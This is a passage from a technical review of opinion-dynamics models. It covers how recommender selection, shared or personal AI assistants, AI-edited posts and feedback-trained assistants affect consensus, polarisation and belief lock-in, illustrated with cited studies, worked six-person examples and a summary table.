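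How strongly a learner favours posts close to the user's opinion depends on how it uses the feedback. Under the approval rule from the rent example, the chance of a like is 1 minus the distance between two opinions, so a post 0.05 away from the user's opinion gets a like 95% of the time and a post 0.35 away gets one 65% of the time. A learner that showed posts in proportion to these rates would show the nearer one only about one and a half times as often. But a learner that maximised likes would show only the nearest posts, so a feed can be very selective even when users only mildly prefer agreement.

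### Selection and narrow-mindedness

A selective feed and a small ε both limit the influence of distant opinions. The bound ε describes how a person responds to an opinion once she has met it, while selection changes only her chance of meeting it. Suppose a user at 0.4 has a bound of 0.5, and her feed rarely shows her posts from people at 0.8. Those posts seldom move her, but each one she sees influences her as much as it would without selection. If her bound were 0.3, they would have no effect however often she saw them.

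A developer can undo a feed's selection of opinions by changing the feed, but adding posts with opinions far from a person's own won't influence someone who ignores them. Field experiments that change people's feeds can therefore help distinguish this selection from people's own tendency to ignore distant opinions.

They also differ in the long run. As long as people with distant opinions still meet occasionally, those meetings eventually bring them together, so selection alone only delays agreement. A split becomes permanent only if a gap wider than ε opens before those meetings can close it.

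### Adding selection to the Deffuant–Weisbuch model

Sîrbu, Pedreschi and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion fragmentation and polarization*, simulated this combination. In each step, the model picks a person i at random and then picks a partner j with probability

p_i(j) = d_ij^(−γ) / Σ_k d_ik^(−γ)

Here d_ij is the distance between the opinions of i and j, and the sum covers everyone except i. The exponent γ is the strength of selection. As before, the two opinions then move to their midpoint if they are within ε of each other.

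Take person C from the last section, who is at 0.4 in a group of six spread evenly from 0 to 1. Her chances of meeting each of the others are as follows:

| Selection γ | B and D (0.2 away) | A and E (0.4 away) | F (0.6 away) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% each | 20% each | 20% |
| 1 | 30% each | 15% each | 10% |
| 2 | 38% each | 10% each | 4% |

Sîrbu and colleagues ran the model 100 times for each setting, with 500 people whose opinions started at random positions between 0 and 1. They weighted clusters by size so that stragglers wouldn't inflate the count. Two equal clusters count as 2, while a 90–10 split counts as about 1.2.

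| Bound ε | Clusters without selection | Clusters with selection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | two | rises towards three as γ grows |
| 0.32 | one | starts to rise before γ = 1, close to two at γ = 1.6 |
| 0.35 | one | starts to rise at about γ = 1.3 |
| above 0.4 | one | one |

Selection turns consensus into polarisation only when it is fairly strong and ε is just above the level needed for consensus. At γ = 1.3, a given person whose opinion is 0.05 away is about 12 times as likely to be chosen as one whose opinion is 0.35 away. The split probably happens because people in the middle, who would otherwise connect the two sides, join a nearby group before they have met enough people from the other side.

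Smaller populations split more easily, and so do populations that start with a gap in the middle of the opinion scale. The effects of the gap and of selection add up, so consensus requires a confidence bound closer to 1.

The "polarization" in the paper's title includes the average distance between people's final opinions. Selection leaves this distance larger than it would otherwise have been, but still smaller than it was at the start. Sîrbu and colleagues prove that no meeting can increase the total distance between all pairs of people. When two people move to their midpoint, anyone outside the interval between them gets closer to one and further from the other by the same amount, while anyone inside it ends up with a smaller total distance to the two.

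### Slow agreement

Selection also slows agreement. With ε = 0.4, the number of meetings needed before opinions settle grows roughly as exp(γ^3.4), so raising γ from 1 to 1.5 requires about 20 times as many meetings. Even at ε = 1, where everyone listens to everyone, many clusters coexist for a long time before they merge. Each meeting reduces the total distance between opinions by an amount proportional to the distance between the two people who meet, and selection mostly pairs people whose opinions are already close.

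Sîrbu and colleagues conclude that real populations might never reach a consensus that the model predicts in the long run. That seems right in principle, but the length of the delay depends partly on a technical choice. The formula would divide by zero for people who agree exactly, so the simulation treats any distance below 0.0001 as 0.0001. If 500 people have formed two equal clusters 0.3 apart, the formula with this minimum puts about one meeting in 3,000 between the clusters at γ = 1, and about one in 365,000 at γ = 1.6.

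No learner could infer opinions from likes to four decimal places. If it treated everyone within 0.01 of a user as equally close, the second figure would be about one in 230. The simulations therefore probably exaggerate how long a learner could separate people who would listen to each other only by choosing which opinions they meet.

### What a network adds

So far, the learner could introduce anyone to anyone. In *From mean-field to complex topologies*, Pansanella, Rossetti and Milli (2022) let people meet only if they were linked in a network. They compared three populations of 250 people: one in which everyone could meet, one with random links (about 25 per person), and one in which a few people had very many links (about 10 per person on average).

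Up to γ = 1.4, the network made little difference. Populations reached consensus at bounds of 0.4 and above, although the agreement became less exact as selection grew. From about γ = 1.6, even the population without network restrictions ended the simulation with ten or more clusters, and a wider bound no longer helped produce consensus. Populations on sparser networks ended with even more clusters. Because the networks differed in both shape and number of links, the comparison doesn't show which of the two was responsible.

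These high counts are compatible with the single cluster that Sîrbu and colleagues found at wide bounds, because Pansanella and colleagues stopped each run after 100,000 rounds, a hundredth of the earlier limit. Many of the remaining clusters were close together and might still have merged.

They also tested networks with four communities, using confidence bounds (ε) of 0.2 and 0.3. When opinions started evenly spread across the whole population, dividing the network into communities reduced the number of clusters under very strong selection. When each community started with its own opinion, the result depended on how far apart those opinions were. If the gaps were larger than ε, the population always ended in four or five clusters, because the communities couldn't merge and strong selection sometimes split one of them.

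The paper concludes that community structure favours consensus, but some of the evidence is weak. In two of the three set-ups, members of each community started in near-perfect agreement, which already limits how many clusters can form.

### A recommender with a cut-off

*Coevolution of Opinion Dynamics and Recommendation System* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2024) studies a learner that never connects users whose opinions are far apart. Each user has an opinion between 0 and 1 on each of m items. In every round, the recommender connects users whose current opinions are similar enough. Each user's opinion on each item then becomes the average of her own and those of everyone she is connected to.

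The recommender's threshold runs the opposite way to the bound of confidence. Chen and colleagues write it as ε, but here it is θ to avoid confusion. Two users are connected if the distance between their opinions is at most

√m · (1 − θ)

At θ = 0 everyone is connected, and at θ = 1 only people who agree exactly are. With one item, the distance cut-off is 1 − θ, so a threshold of 0.8 works like a bound of 0.2. With three items, the same threshold allows a distance of about 0.35.

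As the paper notes, this is the Hegselmann–Krause model with several dimensions. The recommender's cut-off replaces the bound of confidence, so a recommender that never shows anything beyond a fixed distance makes open-minded people behave as if they were narrow-minded. If users also have a bound of their own, the smaller of the two limits applies. Someone watching how opinions changed would have to change the recommender to tell which limit was responsible.

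The system always ends in consensus or in separate clusters. Chen and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the number of clusters. Divide the scale for each item into ⌊1/(1 − θ)⌋ + 1 equal parts, where the half-brackets mean rounding down. Two users who fall in the same part on every item are close enough for the recommender to connect them, so they can't belong to different final clusters. The number of clusters is therefore at most

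(⌊1/(1 − θ)⌋ + 1)^m

and also can't exceed the number of users. With θ = 0.8, this gives a limit of 6 for one item and 216 for three. The limit is far above what usually happens, since an evenly spread population with one item and a bound of 0.2 typically ends in one or two clusters. It does show that a stricter recommender leaves room for more clusters, and that the room grows quickly with the number of items.

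A second version of the recommender compares the direction of people's tastes. Someone who rates two restaurants 0.2 and 0.4 counts as having the same taste as someone who rates them 0.4 and 0.8, because both like the second restaurant twice as much as the first. The recommender connects users whose cosine similarity is at least θ and gives more weight to the more similar ones. Chen and colleagues prove that the largest angle between any two users' tastes never grows, so this version can't make the directions of people's tastes diverge either.

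An example of the first version used 14 users' Yelp ratings of three businesses as starting opinions. With a cut-off of 0.1, no one's opinion changed, because any two different ratings were at least 0.25 apart. At 0.4 the users formed several clusters, and at 0.9 they reached consensus. The example didn't test whether Yelp changes people's tastes, because only the starting opinions came from real data.

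### A video feed without a bound of confidence

In Davidson and Ye's short-video model, people have no bound of confidence, but they watch disagreeable videos for less time. The user's opinion x and the video's position a both lie between −1 and 1. She watches a fraction of the video given by

w = 1 / (1 + exp(−5 · x · a))

and her opinion becomes

x(t+1) = λ · (w · a + (1 − w) · x(t)) + (1 − λ) · x0

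where λ is her susceptibility to influence and x0 is her starting opinion. Like the single-user news recommender of Rossi and colleagues, the model gives that starting opinion a lasting pull.

The recommender scores each available position by how often the user has liked it, how long she has watched it, and its share of everyone's recent likes. It then picks a position at random, and a selectivity setting determines how strongly it favors higher scores. At a selectivity of 7, a score advantage of 0.1 doubles a position's chance of being picked, and at 16 it multiplies that chance by about five. Users never talk to one another, so they influence each other only by making some videos popular.

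Davidson and Ye simulated 500 users for 1,000 rounds with 21 positions on offer. When most users started near neutral, their opinions always became more spread out, and their average distance from the mean rose by about a third at selectivities above 16. The recommender can cause this divergence because it has videos at the very ends of the scale. When the population started in two camps, opinions became slightly less spread out.

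At a selectivity of 7, the outcome depended on the number of video positions. With just the two extremes, both populations became highly polarised, and users liked and watched more than 90% of what they saw. With three to nine positions, one position usually went viral and drew the population towards it. With 11 or more, most users got videos close to their own opinion and changed little. But at high selectivity the neutral population diverged even with 21 positions, so offering many positions protects opinions only if the recommender isn't too selective.

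With 11 positions, polarisation rose when popularity counted for less than half of the score and fell when it counted for more, because a neutral video then tended to go viral. The fall is reassuring only if neutral videos are the ones that go viral in practice, because in runs without a neutral position, the population gathered around a viral video on one side.

The recommender has the least influence when it offers many positions and is only moderately selective, or when users have already formed separate groups of opinion. Strengthening users' attachment to their starting opinions, by lowering λ from 0.9 to 0.2, also greatly reduced its influence, though the overall patterns were similar.

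Some of the polarisation comes from the viewing rule itself. Under the formula, a user at 0.5 watches 92% of a video at 1 but only 8% of a video at −1. With λ = 0.9, the video at 1 moves her to about 0.92, and the video at −1 moves her to about 0.40. A balanced feed of extreme videos would therefore make her more extreme, but a balanced feed moved Rossi and colleagues' reader towards neutral. To isolate the effect of the recommender's choices, one would have to compare each recommender with random videos from the same supply.

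### Where the models disagree

Selection can have opposite effects even within one model. *Segregation Before Polarization* (Zhao, Sasahara and Chen, 2026) models 500 users who can change whom they follow. Users update their opinions much as in the Hegselmann–Krause model, with a bound equivalent to 0.225 on a scale from 0 to 1. They occasionally unfollow someone whose opinion differs from theirs by more than this bound and follow whoever wrote a recommended post they agree with.

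When users changed their contacts about as readily as their opinions, a feed that showed them the opinions closest to their own sorted the network into like-minded groups before opinions had split. But in runs that ended in consensus, this feed tended to cause less temporary polarisation than one that recommended people with shared contacts. A survey taken halfway through a run could therefore make the feed look harmful if it measured contacts, or helpful if it measured opinions.

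Whether the population split depended on whether users could repost, not only on the feed's selection rule. When the network sorted itself first, nearly all runs reached consensus if users posted only their own opinions, but a substantial share ended polarised if users could also repost. Reposting led to more unfollowing because a user can agree with the person who shared a post but reject the opinion in it.

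Users' social contacts outside the feed can counteract the feed's selection of content. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) models users who influence one another through a social network and creators who adapt their content to their audiences. Always recommending the content closest to a user's opinion produced clusters of opinion, and clustering was stronger when recommended content had more influence on users. A recommender that took account of each user's wider social network reduced clustering but also lowered satisfaction, which the paper defines as closeness between users and content. Some loss of satisfaction therefore follows almost by definition.

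Selection can also protect people. Pansanella, Sîrbu and colleagues (2023), in *Mass media impact on opinion evolution in biased digital environments*, added news outlets with fixed positions to the model with exponent γ. Everyone is equally likely to come across an outlet, however far its position is from their own. Selection still increased fragmentation, but it helped prevent a single extreme outlet from drawing the whole population to its position, probably because people far from that position rarely met those the outlet had influenced. Fewer clusters would have been worse here if everyone had adopted the outlet's position.

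The largest disagreements come from the models' assumptions about what happens when people meet. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) reviews models in which people with similar opinions attract each other but people with very different opinions repel each other. If two people with opinions at 0.2 and 0.8 would push each other further apart, a feed that keeps them from meeting prevents that divergence. Sîrbu and colleagues also acknowledge that selection could make consensus easier if some meetings were hostile.

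In other models people exchange arguments, and selecting whom they meet can make their opinions diverge. Suppose two people each know three arguments for a policy and one against, but they differ on which argument counts against it. If one of them adopts the other's favourable view of the argument she had counted against the policy, she then has four arguments for it and none against. People who already agree can therefore make each other more extreme. Starnini and colleagues describe a model of this kind in which a strong tendency to talk to similar people drove a population from consensus into two opposed camps.

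Starnini and colleagues find that personalisation tends to increase polarisation across the models they review, but that the result depends on the combination of the algorithm and how people influence each other. The same feed could therefore delay agreement in one population, prevent hostility in another and create opposed camps in a third.

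## An assistant that takes part in the discussion

The feeds in the last section only affected whose opinions people met. A chatbot also puts a position of its own in front of everyone who asks, and those people go on to discuss the issue with one another. We can add it to the Hegselmann–Krause model as one more voice. A user whose opinion is within ε of the assistant's position m includes m in her average, and a user further away ignores it. If n people are within her range, counting herself, her next opinion is

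x(t+1) = (sum of those n opinions + w · m) / (n + w)

where w is her reliance on the assistant. At w = 1 it counts as much as one person. The outcome then depends on whether m stays fixed, follows the users who approve of it, or differs from user to user.

### A position that never changes

The closest existing work is Hegselmann's short 2014 paper, *Bounded Confidence, Radical Groups, and Charismatic Leaders*, which adds to the bounded-confidence model a group of radicals who all hold the same opinion and never listen to anyone else. A leader who counts as much as ten people has the same effect as ten radicals, so the size of the group corresponds to w. Hegselmann spread 50 ordinary people evenly along the opinion scale, put the radicals at 0.9, and varied ε and the number of radicals.

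More radicals did not always win more converts. For some values of ε, adding radicals slightly reduced the number of converts. For others, a few radicals converted nobody, a larger group suddenly converted everybody, and a still larger group converted fewer people again. Radicals reach distant people only through a chain of intermediate ones. If they pull the nearest people in too quickly, those people move out of range of the next ones along, and the chain breaks.

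Hegselmann ran each setting only once, from a perfectly even starting distribution, and warned that this might hide the effects of irregular starts. But the mechanism doesn't depend on one particular start. In *Opinion dynamics under the influence of radical groups, charismatic leaders*, Hegselmann and Krause (2015) extended the analysis to any constant signal that only people within range can hear, and again found that a more intense signal may have less effect.

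*Inertial Hegselmann-Krause Systems* (2015) proves that opinions converge in a Hegselmann–Krause population with any number of members who never move, provided that everyone else has the same ε. The proof covers several issues at once if the distance between opinions is the ordinary straight-line distance. *Cycles of Arbitrary Period in Multidimensional Heterogeneous Hegselmann-Krause Dynamics* (2026) uses other measures of distance to construct groups with fixed members in which the others cycle forever. The convergence theorem doesn't give the number of clusters, and the survey *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part II* (2018) describes simulations in which that number depended on ε and the number of fixed members in counter-intuitive ways.

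### Six people and a moderate assistant

The six people from the earlier example, who start at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 with ε = 0.21, show how a chain breaks. (The calculations with an assistant are new, not taken from the literature, and follow from the rule above.) Without an assistant, they end in two clusters at 0.33 and 0.67. Now add an assistant that always takes the middle position, 0.5, and counts as one person:

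| Round | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.575 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

At first, only C and D are close enough to hear the assistant. C moves to 0.425, the average of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5. B cannot hear the assistant and stays at 0.2, so the gap between B and C widens to 0.225, too wide for them to influence each other. The same happens between D and E. In round 2, C and D join the assistant at 0.5, while the pairs on either side each settle on their own average.

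A moderate assistant has therefore turned two clusters into three. The average distance between two people ends at 0.37, compared with 0.20 without the assistant, because the assistant pulled away the moderates who would have drawn the others towards the middle.

If each person gave the assistant less than a third of the weight they give a person, C would move by no more than 0.01 in the first round and stay close enough to B for the two to keep influencing each other. All six would eventually reach 0.5, although a very low weight would make this slow. The group also reaches consensus at 0.5 if the assistant keeps its full weight but says nothing in the first round. This gives A time to move to 0.1, and in the next round B moves to 0.233 and C to 0.425, so B and C can still influence each other.

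An example with six people can illustrate a mechanism but can't establish a general law, since slightly different starting opinions or a slightly different confidence bound could change any of these outcomes. It does show that a moderate assistant doesn't necessarily bring people together.

Glass and Glass (2020), in *Social Influence of Competing Groups and Leaders in Opinion Dynamics*, studied rival stubborn groups, whose opinions never change, in the Hegselmann–Krause model. They found that such groups often moderate a population instead of polarising it. In many cases the most successful group was of intermediate size and held an opinion between the centre and the extremes. Small changes in the model's settings could move all the ordinary people from one group to the other, so it would be hard to predict which of two rival assistants would prevail.

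### Ignoring, partly using or fully relying on a model

Li, Su and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Impact of Large Language Models on Collective Opinion Dynamics*, built a larger model of this kind. Opinions run from −1 to 1, so a bound of 0.4 there corresponds to 0.2 on the scale from 0 to 1. The population contains three types of people:

- Those who ignore the language model average the opinions of their contacts within ε.
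- Those who partly rely on it do the same, but add the model's opinion when it is within ε.
- Those who fully rely on it adopt its opinion and ignore everyone else.

The first two types also keep a random share of their previous opinion, which represents stubbornness. Well-connected contacts have more influence, and the language model has the highest possible authority because it could reach everyone. Random events occasionally disturb some people's opinions.

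Li and colleagues varied the language model's opinion, ε and the proportions of the three types across 7,986 combinations, and ran each one 100 times. Only the model's opinion was significantly related to the direction in which the population's average opinion moved.

Their best-known result is about diversity, measured as the standard deviation of final opinions. It averaged 0.370 when everyone partly relied on the language model, 38.6% higher than the 0.267 when nobody used it. It was 0 when everyone fully relied on the model, which follows directly from the rule because people who copy one source must agree.

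Partial reliance led to more diversity only in comparison with no use. Opinions start evenly spread, with a standard deviation of about 0.58, so people became more alike in all three cases. The averages also cover language models with every opinion from −1 to 1. In a separate run with a mixed population, diversity was lowest when the model was neutral and rose as the model became more one-sided. Some of the extra diversity therefore probably comes from a biased model pulling the people in range away from everyone else, as the assistant did with C and D, and few people would count that as a benefit.

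Li and colleagues also recommend a ratio of roughly 4:12:1 between people who ignore, partly use and fully rely on the language model. This ratio matches the settings that gave the largest number of separate opinions, where ε was 0. At ε = 0, people consider only opinions identical to their own, so partial users behave like people who ignore the model, and the ratio is not evidence that partial use helps.

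To counter a model stuck at −1, the researchers occasionally added pairs of people with fixed opposing, neutral or random opinions. All three kinds reduced the shift towards −1, in effect by offsetting the model's constant signal with other constant signals.

The most important limit for our purposes is that Li and colleagues keep the language model's opinion constant, because one person's questions have a negligible effect on its output. That is reasonable for a single conversation, but it leaves out later training on many users' feedback. Their model therefore describes how the assistant influences users, but not how users influence the assistant.

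### Small biases, repeated

An assistant can also influence a discussion by rewriting what people say to one another. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked nine language models to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics while preserving the posts' meaning. The edits still tended to shift posts in one direction, for example towards gun control and against atheism. The models' stated opinions predicted the direction of their edits only moderately well (a correlation of 0.41), so asking a model for its view isn't a reliable test of how it edits.

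To estimate the long-run effect, Tsirtsis and colleagues used the Friedkin–Johnsen model. Each person gives a fixed weight p to her starting opinion and the remaining weight to her contacts' posts, however far those are from her own view. Suppose that every edit keeps a share r of the original opinion and replaces the rest with the position that the AI treats as neutral, ν. If everyone has the same p and influence is balanced across the network, the average opinion eventually moves by

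(1 − p) / (p + (1 − p) · (1 − r))

times the average shift from editing everyone's starting opinion once. With p = 0.1 and r = 0.9, the multiplier is about 4.7. A population that averages 0.5 would see its posts shift by 0.03 at first if ν = 0.8, but its average opinion would end up 0.14 higher. Each person adopts some of the bias from her contacts' edited posts, and the AI adds more when she posts in turn.

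Simulations on a Twitter network of about 80,000 users used edits based on one model's real behaviour and applied them to the posts of 60% of users. The long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. The opinion model has no bound of confidence, so the AI can influence users however far their opinions are from its own. The AI's editing bias also stays fixed, and a company can choose that bias. When Tsirtsis and colleagues reproduced a feature on X that uses the Grok model to explain posts, its comments supported anti-abortion posts more often than pro-choice ones. Removing a single guideline, which told Grok to challenge "mainstream narratives", made the difference statistically insignificant.

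### Learning from the users who approve

Suppose instead that the assistant learns from feedback, and that the feedback comes from people who already find its position acceptable. This is plausible, since Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, found in an experiment with 1,000 people that participants preferred assistants that shared their opinions and found them more persuasive. In the six-person example, we can represent such learning by moving the assistant each round to the average opinion of the users within ε of it. Let it start at 0.3:

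| Round | A | B | C | D | E | F | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.225 | 0.375 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.208 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.767 | 0.85 | 0.233 |
| 3 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.772 | 0.772 | 0.772 | 0.253 |
| End | 0.249 | 0.249 | 0.249 | 0.772 | 0.772 | 0.772 | 0.249 |

B and C hear the assistant in the first round. It pulls C down to 0.375, while D, who can't hear it, stays at 0.6. The gap of 0.225 is too wide for C and D to influence each other again. The assistant's position doesn't change yet, because B and C average exactly 0.3. In the next round, A comes into range, and its low opinion pulls the assistant down to 0.233. D, no longer influenced by anyone in the lower half, moves up towards E.

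The two clusters end 0.52 apart instead of 0.33, and the average distance between two people ends at 0.31 instead of 0.20. That average still falls over the run, so the population as a whole hasn't diverged, but C and D, who started as neighbours, have moved much further apart.

The assistant's approval among the users it learns from rises from 90% to 100% under the approval rule from the rent example. D, E and F never come within its range, so the training data never includes their disagreement.

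The group also splits when the assistant is fixed at 0.3, so learning doesn't cause the split. The first round is identical to the one with a learning assistant, and the group ends in two clusters, at 0.3 and 0.77. Learning only determines where the lower cluster settles. C and D differ because of the assistant's starting position.

Whose feedback counts can still change the outcome. If the assistant starts at 0.3 but then moves to the average of all six users, it goes to about 0.5 and stays there. It has already helped B move up to 0.225, so B and C continue to influence each other while the assistant draws C inwards. C and D stop influencing each other, but the assistant still influences both and eventually brings everyone together near 0.5. If the assistant had started at 0.5, using everyone's average would have made no difference, because the assistant would have stayed there and the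 group would still have split into three.

### When an assistant returns users' beliefs to them

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that a shared assistant that learns from everyone could make a population confident in something false, if the assistant and its users keep treating each other's beliefs as new evidence.

In the formal model, n users try to estimate an unknown quantity. In each round, every user makes a noisy measurement of it, and these measurements alone would eventually lead her to the truth. Users don't talk to one another, but each also consults an assistant that has combined the beliefs of all the users. Let a be the weight the assistant gives to each user's stated certainty, and b the weight each user gives to the assistant's. Certainty means the reciprocal of the variance, so two equally good independent measurements give twice the certainty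 of one.

The trouble is double counting. A user's belief enters the assistant's, returns to her as apparently independent support, and goes back to the assistant with greater certainty. The assistant adds up n users' certainty, weighted by a, and each user then takes on a share b of the total. After two rounds, the old evidence has come back multiplied by

n · a · b

If n · a · b is above 1, recycled evidence grows exponentially, while the evidence from users' own measurements grows much more slowly, so early errors outweigh everything learned later. Qiu and colleagues prove that the beliefs converge to the truth with probability 1 if the product is at most 1, and with probability 0 if it is greater. In their simulations, groups reached the truth when the product was 0.9 and settled on false values when it was 1.1.

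With 100 users, the condition holds whenever both weights exceed 0.1. Qiu and colleagues call this condition relatively weak, but it depends on the assistant adding up users' certainty as if each user were an independent source of evidence. If the assistant averaged across users instead, a would be 1/n and the product would be b. Lock-in would then require users to trust the assistant more than themselves. The researchers acknowledge that people tend to give each person's view less weight as a group grows.

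The model also concerns a factual question with a true answer. A population can lock in to a value too, but values have no counterpart to the measurements that ought to correct a false belief. Because the model has no bound of confidence, it can't produce lasting camps of users who trust different sources.

### Simulated users and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues next simulated the loop using ordinary language. GPT-4.1-Nano played 100 people, with opinions taken from an online debating forum, and an authority that summarised their opinions and gave them the summary. On all four topics, including whether population decline benefits future generations, the range of opinions narrowed over the rounds, and opinions ended near 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. On one topic, the population began as two opposed groups with an average opinion near 0.5 and ended close to 0.9.

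Pure averaging with equal weights would have left that population near 0.5, so something else moved it. Some arguments may have been more persuasive, or GPT-4.1-Nano may have been biased toward certain conclusions. Because the same model played everyone, its biases could be mistaken for the population's. The instructions also described the authority as an expert and specified how much each person should trust it. A comparison with an authority that never learned would show how much of the movement depended on the feedback loop.

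The strongest part of the paper uses real data from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT models, recorded on a third-party site over a year. Qiu and colleagues removed repetitive messages that probably came from automated programs, extracted the concepts in the rest and arranged them in a tree from general to specific. They mainly measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts are in the tree. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion.

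They first checked whether diversity fell over time. Diversity fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users, and both trends were statistically significant. They then looked for sudden changes in the trend when the site switched to a new version, since most other influences change gradually. The main measure turned downwards at all three switches they could test, although results for one version were less consistent on other measures.

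A further analysis followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for who they were, the date and their pattern of use. All six measures pointed to lower diversity after version changes, but only two were statistically significant. The main measure narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07).

These results fit the hypothesis without confirming it. A new version differs from the old one in many ways besides having learned from newer human data, so even if the switch had a real effect, the feedback loop may not be the cause. Qiu and colleagues write that they don't yet know why diversity dropped and call for randomised experiments.

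The diversity of concepts is also only an indirect measure of opinion. Two users who argue for and against abortion raise the same concept, and a user who changes sides may keep raising it. Diversity could therefore fall while disagreement stayed the same, or hold steady while everyone came to agree. Detecting lock-in, in the sense of a collective opinion that is hard to leave, would require tracking people's positions and how those people respond to contrary evidence.

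### How fast a shared assistant should learn

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, also study an assistant that retrains on its users' beliefs, but they let users influence one another. In the notation used earlier, the assistant follows

m(t+1) = m(t) + λ · (weighted average of users' opinions − m(t))

and user i follows

x_i(t+1) = (1 − β_i) · (weighted average of her contacts' opinions) + β_i · m(t)

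where β_i is her reliance on the assistant. The weights in the first equation represent whose views dominate the training data. Nobody has a bound of confidence, and Acemoglu and colleagues prove that everyone still reaches consensus, as in DeGroot averaging. The assistant can change only where that consensus lies.

The paper judges the consensus by its distance from the plain average of everyone's initial information. Without an assistant, a social network's consensus can differ from this average because members of a large, close-knit group hear the same views repeatedly and gain too much influence. Training weights could correct the imbalance, but a developer rarely knows how segregated the network is or how heavily each group relies on the assistant. The paper therefore looks for weights that bring the consensus closer to the average across a range of these conditions.

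For two sufficiently segregated groups, some range of training weights improves the consensus under all the conditions considered if the learning speed λ is below a threshold. Above the threshold, there is essentially no such range. A fast learner keeps taking in opinions that its own previous answers and the larger group have already shaped, and returns them to everyone. In the tracking model for a single user, faster learning instead reduced her drift, because the assistant followed her more closely. A shared assistant that learns quickly follows whoever currently dominates the conversation.

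If the majority is twice the size of the minority, giving the majority more than 80% of the training weight always makes the consensus worse, and the effect grows as the groups become more segregated. Favouring the minority can improve the consensus, but when users rely little on the assistant, it does so only at intermediate levels of segregation.

Acemoglu and colleagues also prove that separate assistants trained on particular topics improve on having no assistant, and that replacing them with one global assistant makes results worse on at least one topic. This partly follows from the example's assumptions. Only one group has first-hand information about each topic, the other group starts from zero, and the topic's assistant learns from the informed group. For a contested value, nobody could say in advance which group is informed.

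ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *How predictions drive consensus* describes a related model, in which a platform predicts people's opinions, the predictions influence those people, and the platform trains on the result. Even perfectly accurate predictions made opinions more alike, so making a learner more accurate isn't enough to remove its influence on a population.

### A separate position for each user

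Personal assistants give each user a different m. Suppose each of the six people has an assistant that always repeats her current opinion and counts as one person. She then counts her own opinion twice, so it changes more slowly. With this perfect mirroring, the group still splits, but in round 7 instead of round 5, and the clusters end at about 0.33 and 0.67, as before.

If the assistants instead remember each user's first opinion and never update it, the group settles at 0.12, 0.24, 0.41, 0.59, 0.76 and 0.88 rather than forming clusters. Each person, anchored by her assistant, moves a little towards her neighbours until the assistant's pull balances theirs.

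Real personal assistants do more than repeat people's opinions. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an assistant about as sycophantic as the average commercial model made people's choices less polarised. An assistant can flatter a user and still tell her something that moves her opinion closer to other people's. A model that represents the assistant only as a position on a single line can't capture this.

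### Conditions and outcomes

The table below collects these results. "Proved" means a theorem covers the case under the model's assumptions, "simulated" means researchers found the outcome in computer runs, and "illustrated" means only the six-person calculation supports it.

| Assistant and starting position | Bound ε | Reliance | Learning | Outcome favoured | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, any position | same for everyone | any fixed weight | none | opinions settle, in any number of clusters | proved (*Inertial Hegselmann-Krause Systems*) |
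| Shared, near one end | certain middle values | rising | none | sometimes fewer converts | simulated (Hegselmann) |
| Shared, at 0.5 | 0.21 | one person's weight | none | three clusters | illustrated |
| Shared, at 0.5 | 0.21 | under a third of a person's weight | none | consensus at 0.5 | illustrated |
| Shared, average over many positions | average over many bounds | everyone partly relies | none | more spread than without it | simulated (Li and colleagues) |
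| Shared, any position | any | everyone fully relies | none | consensus at the assistant's position | proved (follows from the rule) |
| Shared, edits posts towards one position | no cut-off | people respond to edited posts | none | average moves towards that position, often by more than one edit would move it | proved for simple edits, simulated for real ones (Tsirtsis and colleagues) |
| Shared, at 0.3 | 0.21 | one person's weight | every round, from users in range | two clusters, further apart than without it | illustrated |
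| Shared, at 0.3 | 0.21 | one person's weight | every round, from everyone | consensus near 0.5 | illustrated |
| Shared, combines users' beliefs | no cut-off | n · a · b above 1 | every round, from everyone | lock-in to a false belief | proved (Qiu and colleagues) |
| Shared, starts at a weighted average of users | no cut-off | everyone partly relies | any speed | consensus, harder to make accurate across networks if learning is fast | proved (Acemoglu and colleagues) |
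| Personal, at the user's current opinion | 0.21 | one person's weight | immediate | the same two clusters, later | illustrated |
| Personal, at the user's first opinion | 0.21 | one person's weight | none | six separate opinions | illustrated |

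## Whether people are influenced as these models assume

The six people in the earlier example would eventually have agreed if opinions more than ε from their own had influenced them even slightly. Many of the results about clusters therefore depend on whether real people have such a cut-off, which experiments can test.

### Four ways influence could depend on distance

A person who encounters another opinion may move part of the way towards it. In the Deffuant–Weisbuch model, she moves the same fraction of the distance whenever the two opinions are no more than ε apart, and doesn't move otherwise. Her shift should therefore grow with distance up to ε, then drop to zero. The table compares this pattern with three others, using made-up numbers.

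| Pattern | Share of the gap she closes at a distance of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9 | Long-run prediction if everyone can meet |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off at 0.3 | 50%, 0%, 0% | one or more clusters, depending on ε |
| Constant share | 50%, 50%, 50% | consensus |
| Smooth decline | 45%, 30%, 5% | consensus, but slowly if the decline is steep |
| Decline, then repulsion | 40%, 10%, −40% | consensus, or two camps at the ends of the scale |

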